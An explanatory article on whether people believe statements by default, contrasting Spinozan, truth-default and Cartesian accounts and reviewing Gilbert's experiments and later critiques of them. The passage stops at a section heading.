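# Believing by default: how source credibility and plausibility decide whether people accept what they are told, including by AI

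## What does it mean to believe something by default?

To believe a statement by default is to take it as true without first deciding that it is. Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether people do this, and psychologists have tested it in laboratories since 1990. The question bears on how people detect lies, how readers pick up false beliefs from a text and, more recently, what people do with answers from AI systems.

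A traveller in an unfamiliar station asks a stranger which platform the Edinburgh train leaves from, and the stranger says "Platform 4". The traveller understands the statement, meaning she knows what would make it true. She may accept it, meaning she treats it as true in her thinking or actions, for instance by no longer looking for the departures board. She may remember it as true and pass it on as fact when another passenger asks her the same question ten minutes later. And she may act on it by walking to Platform 4.

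Usually all four happen together, so there is no reason to tell them apart. But the traveller might walk to Platform 4 without accepting what she was told, only because it is close and easy to check. Or a guard might call out "No, Platform 7" just as her phone rings, and an hour later she recalls that the train left from 4. She may have believed the stranger at once and kept that belief despite the correction, or she may never have decided which platform was right and just repeated the stranger's number. Her answer would be the same in both cases. Psychologists cannot observe acceptance directly, so they infer it from what people remember or do afterwards, and much of the dispute over belief by default is about whether that inference is sound.

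### Two libraries

Descartes held that the mind first entertains an idea, and the will then affirms it, denies it or holds off. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* quotes his conclusion that we can "withhold our assent in doubtful matters and hence avoid error." Spinoza denied that there are two steps, writing that will and understanding "are one and the same". He argued on metaphysical grounds that every idea in a human mind is also an idea in God's intellect, and that ideas in God are true, so every idea, taken by itself, carries its own affirmation. The psychologists who named their hypothesis after him did not adopt this argument, and their work does not depend on it.

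Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) first borrowed the two positions in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, treating them as rival descriptions of a mental process. On the Cartesian account, a person can understand an idea without judging it true or false, then accept or reject it in a single, controllable assessment. On the Spinozan account, to understand a statement is already to represent it as true, and a person who finds it false has to go back and change that representation. On this account, someone who hears that soft cheese will lure an armadillo out of a thicket must believe it for a moment.

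To show how the two processes differ, Gilbert and his co-authors compared the mind to a library of a few million books, only a few of them fiction, whose librarian wants to tell fiction from nonfiction by looking at the spines. She could put a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on every work of nonfiction. Or she could tag only the fiction, which takes much less work. If one book in fifty is fiction, she uses one tag for every fifty that the red-and-blue method needs. But a book without a tag is then taken to be nonfiction, so a new novel that nobody has opened looks the same as a work of history. Under the red-and-blue method, a missing tag would mean only that the librarian has not read the book yet.

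The red-and-blue library represents Descartes's view of the mind, and the other represents Spinoza's. A book's arrival on the shelf stands for understanding a statement, reading the book stands for assessing it, and the tag stands for the result of that assessment.

If a visitor standing outside the window asks about a book the librarian read long ago, the librarian answers correctly under either system, so the visitor cannot tell which one she uses. To find out, the visitor has to slip a new book onto the shelf (*War of the Worlds*, in the original example) and ask about it before the librarian can open it. In the red-and-blue library, the librarian says that she does not know yet and that the visitor should return tomorrow. In the library that tags only fiction, she wrongly says that the book is nonfiction.

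Many of the experiments involve interruptions because the two processes give the same result whenever a person has time to finish, and can be told apart only when she doesn't. Experimenters impose a cognitive load, meaning a second task or a time limit that leaves less attention for the statement, and check whether people make one kind of error more than the other. On the Spinozan account, people under load should mistake false statements for true ones without also mistaking true ones for false. On the Cartesian account, load should impair acceptance as much as rejection, since both come out of the same assessment.

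Gilbert and colleagues admitted that the Spinozan account does not match how believing feels. When a friend claims that dachshunds enjoy sleeping on fresh asphalt, we seem to set the claim aside while we think about dachshunds. They responded by comparing understanding speech to perception. A driver who sees a dachshund lying in the road swerves without first considering whether to believe her eyes. If the capacity to understand speech grew out of the capacity to perceive, then hearing someone shout that a rhinoceros is charging may work much like seeing the rhinoceros, and the feeling of suspending judgment may be an illusion. The analogy makes the hypothesis plausible but does not establish it. One difference is that a sentence comes from a person, who may be wrong or lying.

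### Plausibility and source credibility

A listener who cannot check a statement can still judge it by two things. One is its plausibility, or how well it fits what she already knows or believes. Plausibility ranges from plainly false to plainly true. In a station with a dozen platforms, "Platform 4" is plausible but "Platform 97" is not.

The other is source credibility. Like most researchers, Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, divide it into expertise, which is how well placed the source is to know the truth, and trustworthiness, which is how far the source can be expected to tell it. A fellow tourist at the station may be honest but have no idea where the train goes from, while a taxi driver hoping for a long fare may know exactly and have a reason to mislead.

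Plausibility and credibility often point the same way, which makes it hard to tell which of them led a reader to accept or reject a claim. So researchers write stories in which the two conflict. In the materials Wertgen and Richter used, a character with a high level of expertise may assert that the Atlantic is the biggest ocean in the world, which most readers know is false, while a character with little expertise may correctly say it is the Pacific. Another story they discuss keeps the claim fixed and varies the person making it. A guest at a party, who is either sober or on drugs, reports that there are wolves in the yard. The claim is unlikely in both versions, and the reader has to decide how much the guest's condition should count.

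Everyone in this debate accepts that plausibility and credibility influence what people end up believing, but they disagree about when that influence begins and how the listener regards a claim before then.

### Three claims that people run together

The Spinozan account makes the strongest claim, that belief is part of understanding. On this account, a cue such as absurd content or a shady source can only undo a belief that has already formed. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, again defended the hypothesis that comprehension "includes an initial belief in the information comprehended". The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014) defends one of the strongest versions of this view. He compares believing what we hear to getting angry at a rock, which we do even though we know it makes no sense. He holds that belief formation is at first insensitive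 to everything else we believe. According to the philosophical paper *Belief*, people will often believe a proposition at this first step without considering its prior plausibility or the reliability of its source.

A weaker claim is that people start from a truth default, assuming that a message is true or honest until something triggers doubt. Levine (2014) based a theory of deception on this idea in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* and added that the default is adaptive. People make such an assumption because it usually serves them well, and they could in principle drop it. After reporting their first experiment, Gilbert's group conceded that initial belief might be only "a flexible, heuristic assumption", which people form because most of what they hear is true. They designed their next experiment to test whether people could abandon it.

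The remaining position is that people begin undecided rather than believing or disbelieving by default. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, describe Descartes's view as allowing an initial period of indecision, and Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, develop it into what they call the informed Cartesian account. On this account, people who have to judge a statement before they are ready make their best guess from context and past experience. Since most people tell the truth most of the time, that guess is usually "true". But a police officer whose experience has led him to expect lies from suspects will guess that a suspect is lying, without having believed him first.

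The common summary of this research, that people believe what they are told unless some cue signals otherwise, describes the truth default. Gilbert's Spinozan account is stronger. It holds that people believe everything on first hearing it, so even a strong cue always comes too late to prevent the belief. Citing his experiments for the truth default is not exactly wrong, since people who believe everything at first will also appear to believe until given a reason to stop. But evidence for the truth default does not necessarily support the Spinozan account, and an experiment could refute that account without refuting the truth default.

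### A hurried reader, a warned reader and an absurd claim

The three positions lead to different expectations about particular readers.

| | A reader in a hurry | A reader warned to expect falsehoods | A reader of an absurd claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinozan account | Believes the claim, because hurry cuts off the later step of rejecting it | Still believes each claim first; the warning can only help her correct it | Believes it for a moment, then rejects it |
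| Truth default | Believes the claim, unless a reason for doubt is plain enough to register in time | Suspends the assumption of truth, or reverses it | Doubts it, because its absurdity is a trigger |
| Informed Cartesian account | Is undecided; if she must answer, usually guesses "true" | Is undecided; guesses "false" more often | Leans towards "false" from the start |

The column for the hurried reader is the least informative, although the research began there, because any of the three would produce a truth bias, the measured tendency to judge or remember statements as true more often than as false. Suppose the red-and-blue librarian has to call out either "fiction" or "nonfiction" and cannot say "come back tomorrow". She knows that most of her books are nonfiction, so she calls out "nonfiction", and the visitor at the window cannot tell her from a librarian who tags only the fiction.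 To tell them apart, the visitor has to let her say that she does not know. The central prediction of Street and Kingstone's account is that hurried people should answer "unsure" when given that option, and the truth bias should disappear. If people already believe the statement, as the Spinozan account has it, the extra option should make no difference.

Warning people that they may be lied to is more revealing, especially when they are also hurried. Gilbert and his colleagues reasoned that if initial belief is a flexible assumption, people who expect lies, such as the audience at a propagandist's speech, should adopt a "skeptic's set". They should represent incoming statements as false and then recode a select few as true, just as a library that holds mostly fiction would do better to tag its nonfiction. If they are interrupted, they should tend to mistake true statements for false ones,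 which is the reverse of the usual error. The strongest form of the Spinozan account rules out this reversal. The informed Cartesian account also allows it, but because the warning changes what the reader knows about the situation and therefore what she guesses. A reversal would therefore count against the strong Spinozan account without showing whether the flexible-assumption account or the informed Cartesian account is right.

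Absurd claims can test whether people use what they know before they believe a claim or only afterwards. *Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) points out that if people accept every new proposition before they assess it, as Gilbert holds, plausibility cannot affect what they initially believe. A reader under enough cognitive load should then believe absurd claims about as readily as reasonable ones. Without load, all three accounts predict that she will reject an absurd claim, and they differ only over whether she first believes it for a moment, which she may not notice. It is unclear how long that belief would last. Street and Kingstone point out that the Spinozan account describes the initial belief as automatic and rapid but has never specified a time scale, which makes it difficult to say when a failure to find the belief should count against the theory.

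The truth default is also ambiguous. Its defenders say that absurdity triggers doubt, but they could mean either that absurdity stops the reader from accepting a claim or that it makes her give the claim up a fraction of a second after accepting it. The second reading is hard to distinguish from the Spinozan account, and Street and Kingstone describe Levine's claim as weaker than Gilbert's but consistent with it. The difference may hardly matter to someone studying lies told in conversation, where half a second's delay still leaves time for doubt, but it matters a good deal when a reader's attention moves on before she begins to doubt.

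## What did Gilbert's experiments show?

Gilbert's group drew readers' attention away from a statement after they had understood it but before they had finished judging it. The researchers then checked whether this made readers mistake more false statements for true ones without also making them mistake more true ones for false, as the Spinozan account predicts.

Gilbert and colleagues began with statements that nobody could judge from prior knowledge, and chose when to tell readers whether each one was true. They avoided ordinary statements because someone who reads that pelicans are mammals may start to reject the idea before finishing the sentence, and the experimenter cannot know when.

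### "A twyrin is a doctor"

Thirty-five women at the University of Texas took part in the first study, which they thought was about how people pick up a language in a foreign country. A computer showed each of them 28 sentences, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each, with a nonsense word presented as a Hopi noun. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds, though on some trials no word appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. The experimenter told her that response speed might be related to language learning, but the tone was meant to distract her from the word she had just read.

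Afterwards the computer showed her twelve of the sentences as questions ("Is a twyrin a doctor?"), mixed with nine questions about sentences she had never seen. She could answer "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

Interrupting students with a tone made almost no difference to how often they correctly identified true sentences (55% without the tone, 58% with it). For false sentences, the figure fell from 55% to 35%. The table also shows the percentage of errors, and the last column gives the remainder.

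| | Called true | Called false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sentence, no tone | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| True sentence, tone | 58 | 17 | 25 |
| False sentence, no tone | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| False sentence, tone | 33 | 35 | 32 |

Of the twenty points that the false sentences lost, twelve went to "true", the error the Spinozan account predicts. The other eight went to the last column, which is mostly "no information", the answer expected from someone who has not yet assessed the sentence. On a pure Spinozan account, students interrupted by the tone before they could reject a false sentence should have answered "true", but the interrupted students divided their answers almost equally between the three columns. The tone may have come too late for some of them, since three-quarters of a second is long enough to read a word and act on it. The Cartesian account does not fit the table well either, because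 it predicts that the tone would also reduce correct answers for true sentences, and it did not.

The difference between interruption's effects on true and false sentences had a p value of .028, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about three times in a hundred if interruption affected both kinds alike. The most direct test of Spinoza's claim was whether interruption led students to call more false sentences true. Its p value was .067, above the usual cut-off of .05.

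These percentages come from a small number of answers. Each student was given only two false sentences with a tone, and the researchers dropped two students who had failed to respond to a tone, which left 33 students and 66 answers. At 35%, about 23 of those answers were correct, roughly 13 fewer than the 36 expected at the uninterrupted rate.

The students were also slightly slower to react to the tone when it followed "false" (577 milliseconds) than when it followed "true" (537 milliseconds; p = .058). Gilbert and his co-authors took this as a hint that processing a false statement takes extra mental work. The difference would also make sense if the word "false" is harder to understand than the word "true".

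### Were the students guessing?

A student who has lost track of a sentence may guess "true", and enough such guesses would produce the same pattern even if nobody believed the sentences. Gilbert and his colleagues considered two ways this could happen.

Forgetting and guessing do not explain why students called interrupted false sentences true. Students mistook 9% of the interrupted sentences for ones they had never seen, against 8% of the uninterrupted ones, so the tone had not made them forget. And when they wrongly thought they recognised one of the nine new sentences, they usually called it false. They called 8% of the new sentences false and 3% true.

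Students might also have remembered a sentence but not its verdict. The researchers reasoned that people who are unsure take longer to answer, so they compared response times. Students were no slower after an interruption, and if anything they were faster. They took an average of 4.2 seconds to answer for interrupted sentences and 4.9 seconds for uninterrupted ones. When they made the key mistake of calling a false sentence true, they took 3.4 seconds if the tone had interrupted them and 4.0 seconds if it had not.

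The first reply is convincing. The second works only if guessing is slow, but some guesses are quick. A student who recognises "A twyrin is a doctor" but does not remember the verdict could immediately apply a rule of thumb, such as that most sentences people show her are true. The new sentences do not rule this out, because a student who has never seen a sentence is in a different position from one who finds it familiar. Street and Kingstone's informed Cartesian account relies on such quick guesses.

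### Smiles that came with a warning

The second study tested whether people who know in advance that something is false can avoid believing it even at first.

The statements this time were smiles, which Gilbert and his colleagues treated as a wordless way of saying "I am happy". Twenty female students watched a video of sixteen smiling men. The experimenters told them that each man had gone through a procedure that made him either happy or sad, and had then smiled for the camera on request. Each face appeared for three seconds, and the word "true" or "false" appeared for two seconds before or after it. On some trials a high or low tone followed, and the student had to press the matching button. She then saw eight of the faces again and decided whether each man's happiness had been true or false.

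The results followed the same pattern as the Hopi study. Interrupting students with the tone barely changed their accuracy on sincere smiles (60% without it, 65% with it) but cut their accuracy on false smiles from 65% to 35%. Students who saw the word "false" before the face were just as likely to misjudge the false smiles as those who saw it afterwards. Gilbert's group concluded that knowing in advance had not enabled students to take in a smile as false from the start.

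The test had only two answers, so students who called 35% of the false smiles false called the other 65% true, the same share as for the sincere smiles. After an interruption, then, their answers showed no effect of the verdict, only a lean towards "true". The Spinozan account predicts this result if the tone interrupted every student in time. The same result would also occur if the tone erased the verdict and the students, who had no "no information" button, guessed "true" about two times in three. Gilbert and his colleagues did check whether the smiles looked genuine. Two judges who did not know which smiles were which rated them 4.9 on a scale from 1 (very insincere) to 9 (very sincere), so the faces themselves gave no strong reason to guess "true". The students could still have based their guesses on their general experience of people who smile.

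The evidence about the warning is even weaker. Each student saw only one interrupted smile that came after the word "false" and one that came before it. The researchers excluded two students, one because the equipment failed and one because she did not believe the cover story, which left eighteen answers of each kind. They found no sign that the warning mattered, but with so few answers they could have missed anything short of a very large effect.

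The timing is also odd. According to the paper, a student who was given a warning read "false", then looked at the face for three seconds, and only then heard the tone. Gilbert and his co-authors say in a footnote that people need only believe what they comprehend "for an instant". If so, she had plenty of time to believe the smile was genuine and then stop believing it before the tone. Either taking back a belief is far slower than forming one, or the tone disturbed something else, such as her memory of which word went with which face.

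### Glarks

The third study used no interruption and tested what happens when people read a false sentence without judging whether it is true. On the Spinozan account, this should leave the same kind of record as judging the sentence true, so people should later be more likely to believe it.

Thirty students, mostly men this time, learned twenty facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. Each fact ("Glarks are covered with long white fur") appeared three times, and all the students said afterwards that they had had ample chance to learn the facts. They then saw a series of sentences, some true ("Glarks have white fur") and some false ("Glarks have brown fur"). Before each one, they got an instruction from the computer either to decide whether it was true or only to read it as fast as they could. The same sentence appeared again about ten seconds later. So that nobody would skip the reading,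 the researchers set up a fake eye tracker, which was a nonworking camera pointed at the student's face and surrounded by nonworking electronic boxes. They also included nonsense such as "Glarks have tired fur" to keep people alert.

Students correctly judged 91.6% of true sentences and 83.1% of false ones when they had not already seen them in the test. When they had speed-read a sentence ten seconds earlier, they did better on true ones (95.9%) and worse on false ones (75.5%). Reading a sentence without judging it had made it seem truer, even though the students had learned minutes before that glarks have white fur.

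Response times support the idea that participants only read the sentences they were not asked to judge. They took 1.3 seconds to read a sentence and 1.9 seconds to judge one. They were slower to judge false sentences than true ones but read both at the same speed, which suggests that they were not checking whether the sentences were true as they read.

The obvious rival explanation is familiarity. Psychologists already knew that people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have met it before, and the students had already seen the sentences they speed-read. Gilbert and his colleagues replied that familiarity alone could not be responsible, because students who had *judged* a false sentence the first time did better on it the second time. This doesn't rule familiarity out, because a student who pressed "no" ten seconds ago can remember doing so, and that memory, which a student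 who only read the sentence doesn't have, could easily outweigh any effect of familiarity.

The effect was also modest. Each student judged five false sentences after speed-reading them, so a fall of 7.6 points means about eleven extra mistakes among 29 students (the researchers left one out for not following instructions). Even after reading "Glarks have brown fur" with no chance to object, students rejected sentences of this kind three times out of four. Gilbert attributed the mistakes to students having two records of the same sentence, one marked true from the reading and one marked false from the judging, and occasionally relying on the wrong one.

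Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, who later challenged the Spinozan account, noted that most of the evidence for it comes from made-up facts of this kind. Participants had no prior knowledge of glarks, so the study cannot show how people treat a false claim about something they have known for years.

### How firm are the 1990 results?

The main test in each of the three studies passed the .05 significance threshold, but none passed it by much. In the smiling-faces study, which had eighteen people, the test statistic was 4.50 and the threshold was about 4.45. If one student had answered differently, the result might not have been significant.

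Three quite different procedures gave results in the same direction, which supports Gilbert's conclusion. But small studies that narrowly reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If the true effects were exactly as large as the measured ones, groups of this size would detect each effect only a little more than half the time. By a rough calculation, the chance of detecting all three would be about one in six. That is not low enough to be suspicious, but anyone repeating the studies at the same size should expect some failures even if Gilbert was right.

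Besides their three studies, Gilbert and his colleagues cited earlier research. In studies of language, people confirm true sentences faster than they reject false ones. Herbert Clark and William Chase had explained this with a model in which the listener starts with a "truth index" set to true and changes it only on finding a mismatch, which is close to Spinoza's view. Distraction also makes people easier to persuade and more inclined to take others at their word. And people who are testing an idea tend to look for evidence that would confirm it, which makes sense if merely entertaining the idea has already inclined them to believe it. Gilbert and his colleagues acknowledged that all of these findings had other explanations at the time. The Spinozan account is worth taking seriously because it can explain so many of them together, but they don't test it.

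### Sentencing a robber on false evidence

Whether a twyrin was a doctor had no consequences for anyone. Three years later, in *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested whether people would act on statements they knew to be false when doing so would affect someone else.

Marsh and Yang (2017) describe the first of three experiments, in which participants played the role of a judge and read reports of robberies that mixed true and false statements. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) give the rest of the design in *The Power of the Truth Bias*. True statements appeared in black and false ones in red. Each participant read two reports, and the false statements made the crime look worse in one and milder in the other. While reading the red statements, half of the participants also had to search for a particular digit among numbers on the screen. Everyone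 then proposed a prison term for each robber and took a memory test.

An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives the average prison sentences that participants recommended. Participants without the digit task recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Participants with the digit task recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it worse, even though the statements were printed in a colour that meant they should be ignored.

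This effect is much bigger than any in the 1990 studies. To plan a replication, Pantazi and her colleagues calculated its size as f = .68, on a scale where they treat .25 as medium. By their calculation, twelve participants would be enough to detect an effect that large. They tested 82 students, analyzed data from 74, and found that false statements swayed participants whether or not they were distracted.

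In the memory test, distracted participants misremembered more of the false statements as true but were no worse than the others on the true ones. This resembles the Hopi result, but the digit task ran only while people were reading the false statements, so there was no reason to expect worse memory of the true ones. In the Hopi study, the tone followed true and false sentences equally often, so the comparison was fair. The crime reports show that distraction makes labelled falsehoods more harmful, but not that it leaves the acceptance of true statements unharmed, which the Hopi study was meant to show.

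Even the undistracted participants, who had time and a clear label, gave the two robbers prison sentences that differed by a year in the direction of the false statements. Pantazi and her colleagues point out that many of Gilbert's analyses never directly tested whether undistracted people were biased towards truth. If they were, a lack of attention cannot be the whole reason people fail to reject what they have read.

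The second experiment again gave participants false information about a criminal defendant and distracted some of them. In the third, participants read false information about a college student, some of them under time pressure, and then said how much they liked the student. In both experiments, the distracted or hurried participants used the false information in their judgments. Because the third experiment had no distracting task involving digits or tones, its result suggests that the effect does not depend on doing two things at once.

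### What would follow if the results hold?

Taken at face value, the experiments show that rejecting a statement takes attention or time that accepting it does not, and that a statement people have understood can influence them even when it is labelled false, including when they are deciding someone's future. Hasson (2005), whose own experiments challenged the Spinozan account, granted that the existing evidence seemed to favour it.

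Most of these findings fit a truth default equally well. If a tone or a string of digits keeps a reason for doubt from registering, someone who starts from that default will make the same mistakes as a Spinozan believer. She will call interrupted Hopi sentences true, and she may well find "Glarks have brown fur" somewhat more believable because she has read it once. The Hopi study in particular cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because the students learned that a sentence was false only after reading it for eight seconds, and by then either kind of reader would have accepted it.

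A woman who reads the word "false" before she sees a smile already has a reason to doubt it. On the Spinozan account, she still cannot suspend her trust, whereas she could if trust were only a habit. If the warning really made no difference, people could not drop this kind of trust when it stopped serving them, and training them to be suspicious would at best make them quicker to correct themselves.

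The red print in the crime reports is relevant to the same point, because readers can see a sentence's colour before they understand the sentence. Distracted participants still believed the false statements printed in red. But they were searching for digits at the time, and may not have noticed or remembered the colour.

Neither design included people who expected most of what they heard to be false, as the listener at a propagandist's speech does. The students who watched the smiling men learned whether each smile was sincere one face at a time, and some were, so they had no reason to become suspicious of smiles in general.

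## Does understanding a statement require believing it?

On the Spinozan account, nobody can understand a statement while leaving open whether it is true, so critics have looked for people who do. They have also asked whether the mistakes that Gilbert's group interpreted as beliefs were guesses, or memory errors that occurred after reading.

### The man without a television

A student who learns that "A twyrin is a doctor" is false has learned almost nothing, since a twyrin could still be anything else. She can store only the sentence and the word "false", and if she forgets the word, she is left with the sentence. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov suspected that sentences of this sort had produced Gilbert's result. Someone who hears that George does not own a television learns that he is unlike most people and perhaps bookish. She can remember that impression without having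 to store "George owns a television" with the label "false", so she has no label to forget if she is interrupted.

To test this, the researchers asked 18 people how much they would learn about a stranger from each of 100 statements, on a scale from 0 to 10. Statements like "This person owns a television" averaged 1.0 if true and 4.8 if false. Statements like "This person drinks tea for breakfast" were not very informative whether true or false. Twenty Princeton students then saw 48 of the statements, each for four seconds under a photograph of a face, along with whether it was true of that person. On some trials a tone followed, and they had to classify it as high or low. Later they saw the faces and statements again and had to recall whether each statement was true of that person.

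For statements that were uninformative when false, the results matched Gilbert's. The tone made students call more of the false statements true but did not affect their memory for the true ones. For statements that were informative when false, the tone had no such effect, and students remembered truth and falsity about equally well. The contrast between the two kinds of statement was clearer (p = .005) than the results of the main 1990 tests, although the group was again small.

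Mandelbaum (2014), in *Thinking is Believing*, gives two replies, the first of which is a dilemma. A listener cannot tell whether denying a claim would be informative until she has considered the claim. Either she believes it while she considers it, as Spinoza held, or she withholds belief and then, for some reason, comes to believe only those false claims whose denial is uninformative. Mandelbaum finds the second option too odd to take seriously. But his dilemma assumes that the students believed the tea statements. If they merely forgot the verdict and guessed, there is no odd pattern of belief to explain.

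His second reply is better. Undergraduates are surprised that somebody has no television and may wonder why. They think about him for longer than they think about somebody who doesn't drink tea for breakfast, so they are more likely to remember the verdict. If so, the experiment measured how memorable the statements were rather than whether people believed them. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to Gilbert's Hopi study. If the verdicts people recall depend on how much they thought about a statement, a wrong answer is poor evidence of what the student believed while she was reading.

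### Waiting for the verdict

Gilbert had also predicted that people who cannot assess a statement will act as though they believe it. Hasson and colleagues tested this without relying on people's recall of verdicts. They used the fact that people recognise a word faster when something they have just read has brought it to mind. Sixteen students read statements such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", each shown under a photograph. They learned at once whether half of the statements were true or false, and knew that the verdict on the other half would come later. A string of letters then flashed up for a quarter of a second, and they pressed a button to indicate whether it was an English word. On some trials it was a word that fits the statement if the statement is true, such as "optimist" for the example above.

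Students recognised such words in an average of 626 milliseconds after a true statement, 698 after an undecided one and 721 after a false one. If they had treated the undecided statements as true, their times after true and undecided statements should have been about the same.

A Spinozan cannot easily explain this by saying that the students believed the statements only briefly. Four seconds is long enough for a belief to form and disappear, but the students had no reason to give up a statement that nobody had called false. A more promising reply uses Mandelbaum's view that belief comes in degrees. The students may have believed the undecided statements somewhat, and the word "true" may have made them believe more firmly. The experiment cannot rule this out because it had no baseline. Every real word was related to the truth or falsity of the preceding statement, so we cannot tell whether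 698 milliseconds is faster than a student's response to an unrelated word.

If people store what a false statement implies, then reading that the optimistic statement was false should have sped up responses to "pessimist" in the study by Hasson's group, but it did not. The researchers suggest that people may first form a general impression ("George is a bad person") and draw the specific inference later, if at all.

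### Separating memory from guessing

The percentage of correct answers includes both people who remember the verdict and people who guess it. Researchers can separate the two with a multinomial model, which describes each answer as the end of a path through a branching tree. In a simple version, a student who remembers the verdict answers correctly. Otherwise she guesses, answering "true" with some fixed probability. Fuller versions add an earlier branch for whether she recognises the statement.

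Suppose students remember half of the verdicts and guess "true" 70% of the time when they don't remember. Out of 100 true statements, they remember 50 and guess 35 of the other 50 correctly, for a total of 85. Out of 100 false statements, they remember 50 and guess only 15 of the rest correctly, for a total of 65. Now suppose a tone cuts their memory to 20% for both kinds of statement and makes them slightly more likely to guess "true".

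| Invented example | Verdicts remembered | Guesses of "true" when not remembered | Correct on true statements | Correct on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tone | 50% | 70% | 85% | 65% |
| Tone | 20% | 80% | 84% | 36% |

Interruption damaged memory for truth and memory for falsity equally, but the lean towards "true" hid the loss for truth and exaggerated it for falsity. A researcher who saw only the last two columns would wrongly conclude that interruption spares memory for truth and ruins memory for falsity.

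To calculate from the scores how many verdicts people remember, the researcher needs a separate estimate of how they guess. One way to get it is to include statements without a verdict and count how often people call them true. If distracted students do so 80% of the time, guessing alone would give them 80% on true statements. Their actual score of 84% is 4 points higher, out of a possible 20, so they remember a fifth of the verdicts. On false statements, guessing alone would give them 20%, and their actual score of 36% is 16 points higher, out of a possible 80, which is also a fifth.

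The calculation assumes that people guess about a verdict they have forgotten in the same way as they guess about one they never saw. The model also counts any lean towards "true" in the absence of memory as guessing, and a Spinozan can answer that this lean reflects the initial belief. So the model cannot explain why people lean towards "true", but it can test what the Spinozan account implies about storage. If people tag only false statements, as the librarian tags only fiction, then true statements have no tag for cognitive load to erase.

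In *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019) found that cognitive load does make people worse at remembering that a statement was labelled "true". According to the Psychonomic Society's account, they suspected that guessing had contaminated the earlier results. Their finding suggests that people do record that a statement is true and can lose that record.

The same two researchers had approached the question differently in a 2013 study, which Peters (2017) describes in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*. Participants read statements from three invented speakers. Hans always told the truth, Paul never did, and Fritz was right half the time. Some participants learned this before reading and others afterwards. The researchers later tested how well they remembered who had said what. People tend to remember whether something was true better than they remember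 a name, so knowing the speakers' records in advance should help them recall the source of any statement they had tagged as true or false. On the Spinozan account, it should help only with Paul's statements. But participants who knew in advance recalled the source equally well for Hans and Paul, and much less well for Fritz.

Peters takes this to show that people stayed neutral about what Fritz said. He considers the reply that they accepted Hans's statements automatically and then had time to endorse them consciously, but answers that this does not explain the poor result for Fritz, whose statements they should also have accepted automatically. The result for Hans is more telling, because a Spinozan can explain the one for Fritz by saying that people stored his statements as true without a tag and so had little to help them recall the source. But then people should have stored Hans's statements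 in the same way, and they evidently had more to help them recall where those came from.

### Letting people answer "unsure"

Street and Richardson asked in 2015 whether the truth bias depends on making people choose between two answers, and their results also favoured Descartes. Street and Kingstone followed this up with short videos of people who were either lying or telling the truth. As Peters describes the design, the word "Truth" or "Lie" appeared after each video, and on some trials participants also had to respond to a tone. Participants later saw a picture of each speaker. Some had to say whether the speaker had lied or told the truth, while others could also answer "unsure". Only those who couldn't answer "unsure" leaned towards "truth".

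In the Hopi study, students called more of the interrupted false sentences true even though they could answer "no information." This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but "no information" was the right answer only when the computer had shown no verdict. A student who knew a verdict had appeared but could not remember which one had no accurate answer available and may well have guessed.

In *Belief*, Nicolas Porot and Mandelbaum object that supporters of the guessing explanation usually compare Gilbert's results with studies that had no cognitive load, although load is what is supposed to stop people from rejecting a statement. That is a reasonable complaint about some of this research, but Street and Kingstone did use a tone, and the 2019 memory study did impose load. Porot and Mandelbaum also cite work by Asp, still under review when they wrote, that measured skin conductance, which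 rises when people sweat slightly. People who misremembered a false sentence as true showed a different response from people who misremembered a true one as false. This would count against random guessing, but less against guessing by familiarity, since someone who goes along with a familiar sentence may well be in a different state from someone who goes against it.

### The crime reports without distraction

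Pantazi and colleagues used the robbery reports again in four experiments, and their results were a problem for both sides. In the first experiment, students in Brussels listened to each report read by a man and a woman. They knew from the start that one of the speakers was reading false details from unrelated cases. Half of the students also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir* ("to have"). Unlike Gilbert's digit task, this one ran during both the true and the false statements.

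The false details influenced the punishments students proposed and their opinions of the robbers at least as much without the counting task as with it. The gap between the harsher and the milder judgments was 0.57 standard deviations for undistracted students and 0.48 for distracted ones. Counting verbs worsened memory for both true and false statements. Both groups misremembered false statements as true more often than true statements as false.

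The second experiment used printed text, green for true and red for false, and asked students to recall the colour of each statement so that they would not favour the answer "true". The third had equal numbers of true and false statements, in case students had learned to expect mostly true ones. The bias appeared both times. In the first and third experiments, students called new statements false more often than true, so they were not calling everything true. In all three experiments, the false details had more effect on the judgments of students who misremembered more false statements, though the correlations were moderate (.30 to .42).

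Guessing cannot easily explain the punishments the students proposed, since nobody had asked them by then to decide what was true. A lack of attention does not explain the punishments either. Pantazi and her colleagues conclude that the error arises after comprehension, when people remember a statement without the label that went with it and the content feels familiar. On this view, someone could reject a statement while reading it and come to believe it later, which reverses Spinoza's order of believing first and rejecting afterwards.

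Their fourth experiment fits this explanation. Students read a short summary of each crime, followed by separate statements with "true" or "false" printed underneath. Overall, they now mistook false statements for true ones no more often than the reverse, although a small bias remained for some statements. People may find it easier to remember a label attached to a single sentence than to part of a story, or a story may make its false details seem to belong.

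A Spinozan can offer another explanation. Porot and Mandelbaum suggest that taking in information can itself use up attention. A listener with nothing else to do may still have no time to reject one detail of a continuous story before the next arrives, whereas separate statements give her that time. This may be right, but it makes the Spinozan account harder to test. If ordinary listening can count as cognitive load, researchers need a way to measure load without counting the mistakes it is supposed to cause.

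### Does a momentary belief count as a belief?

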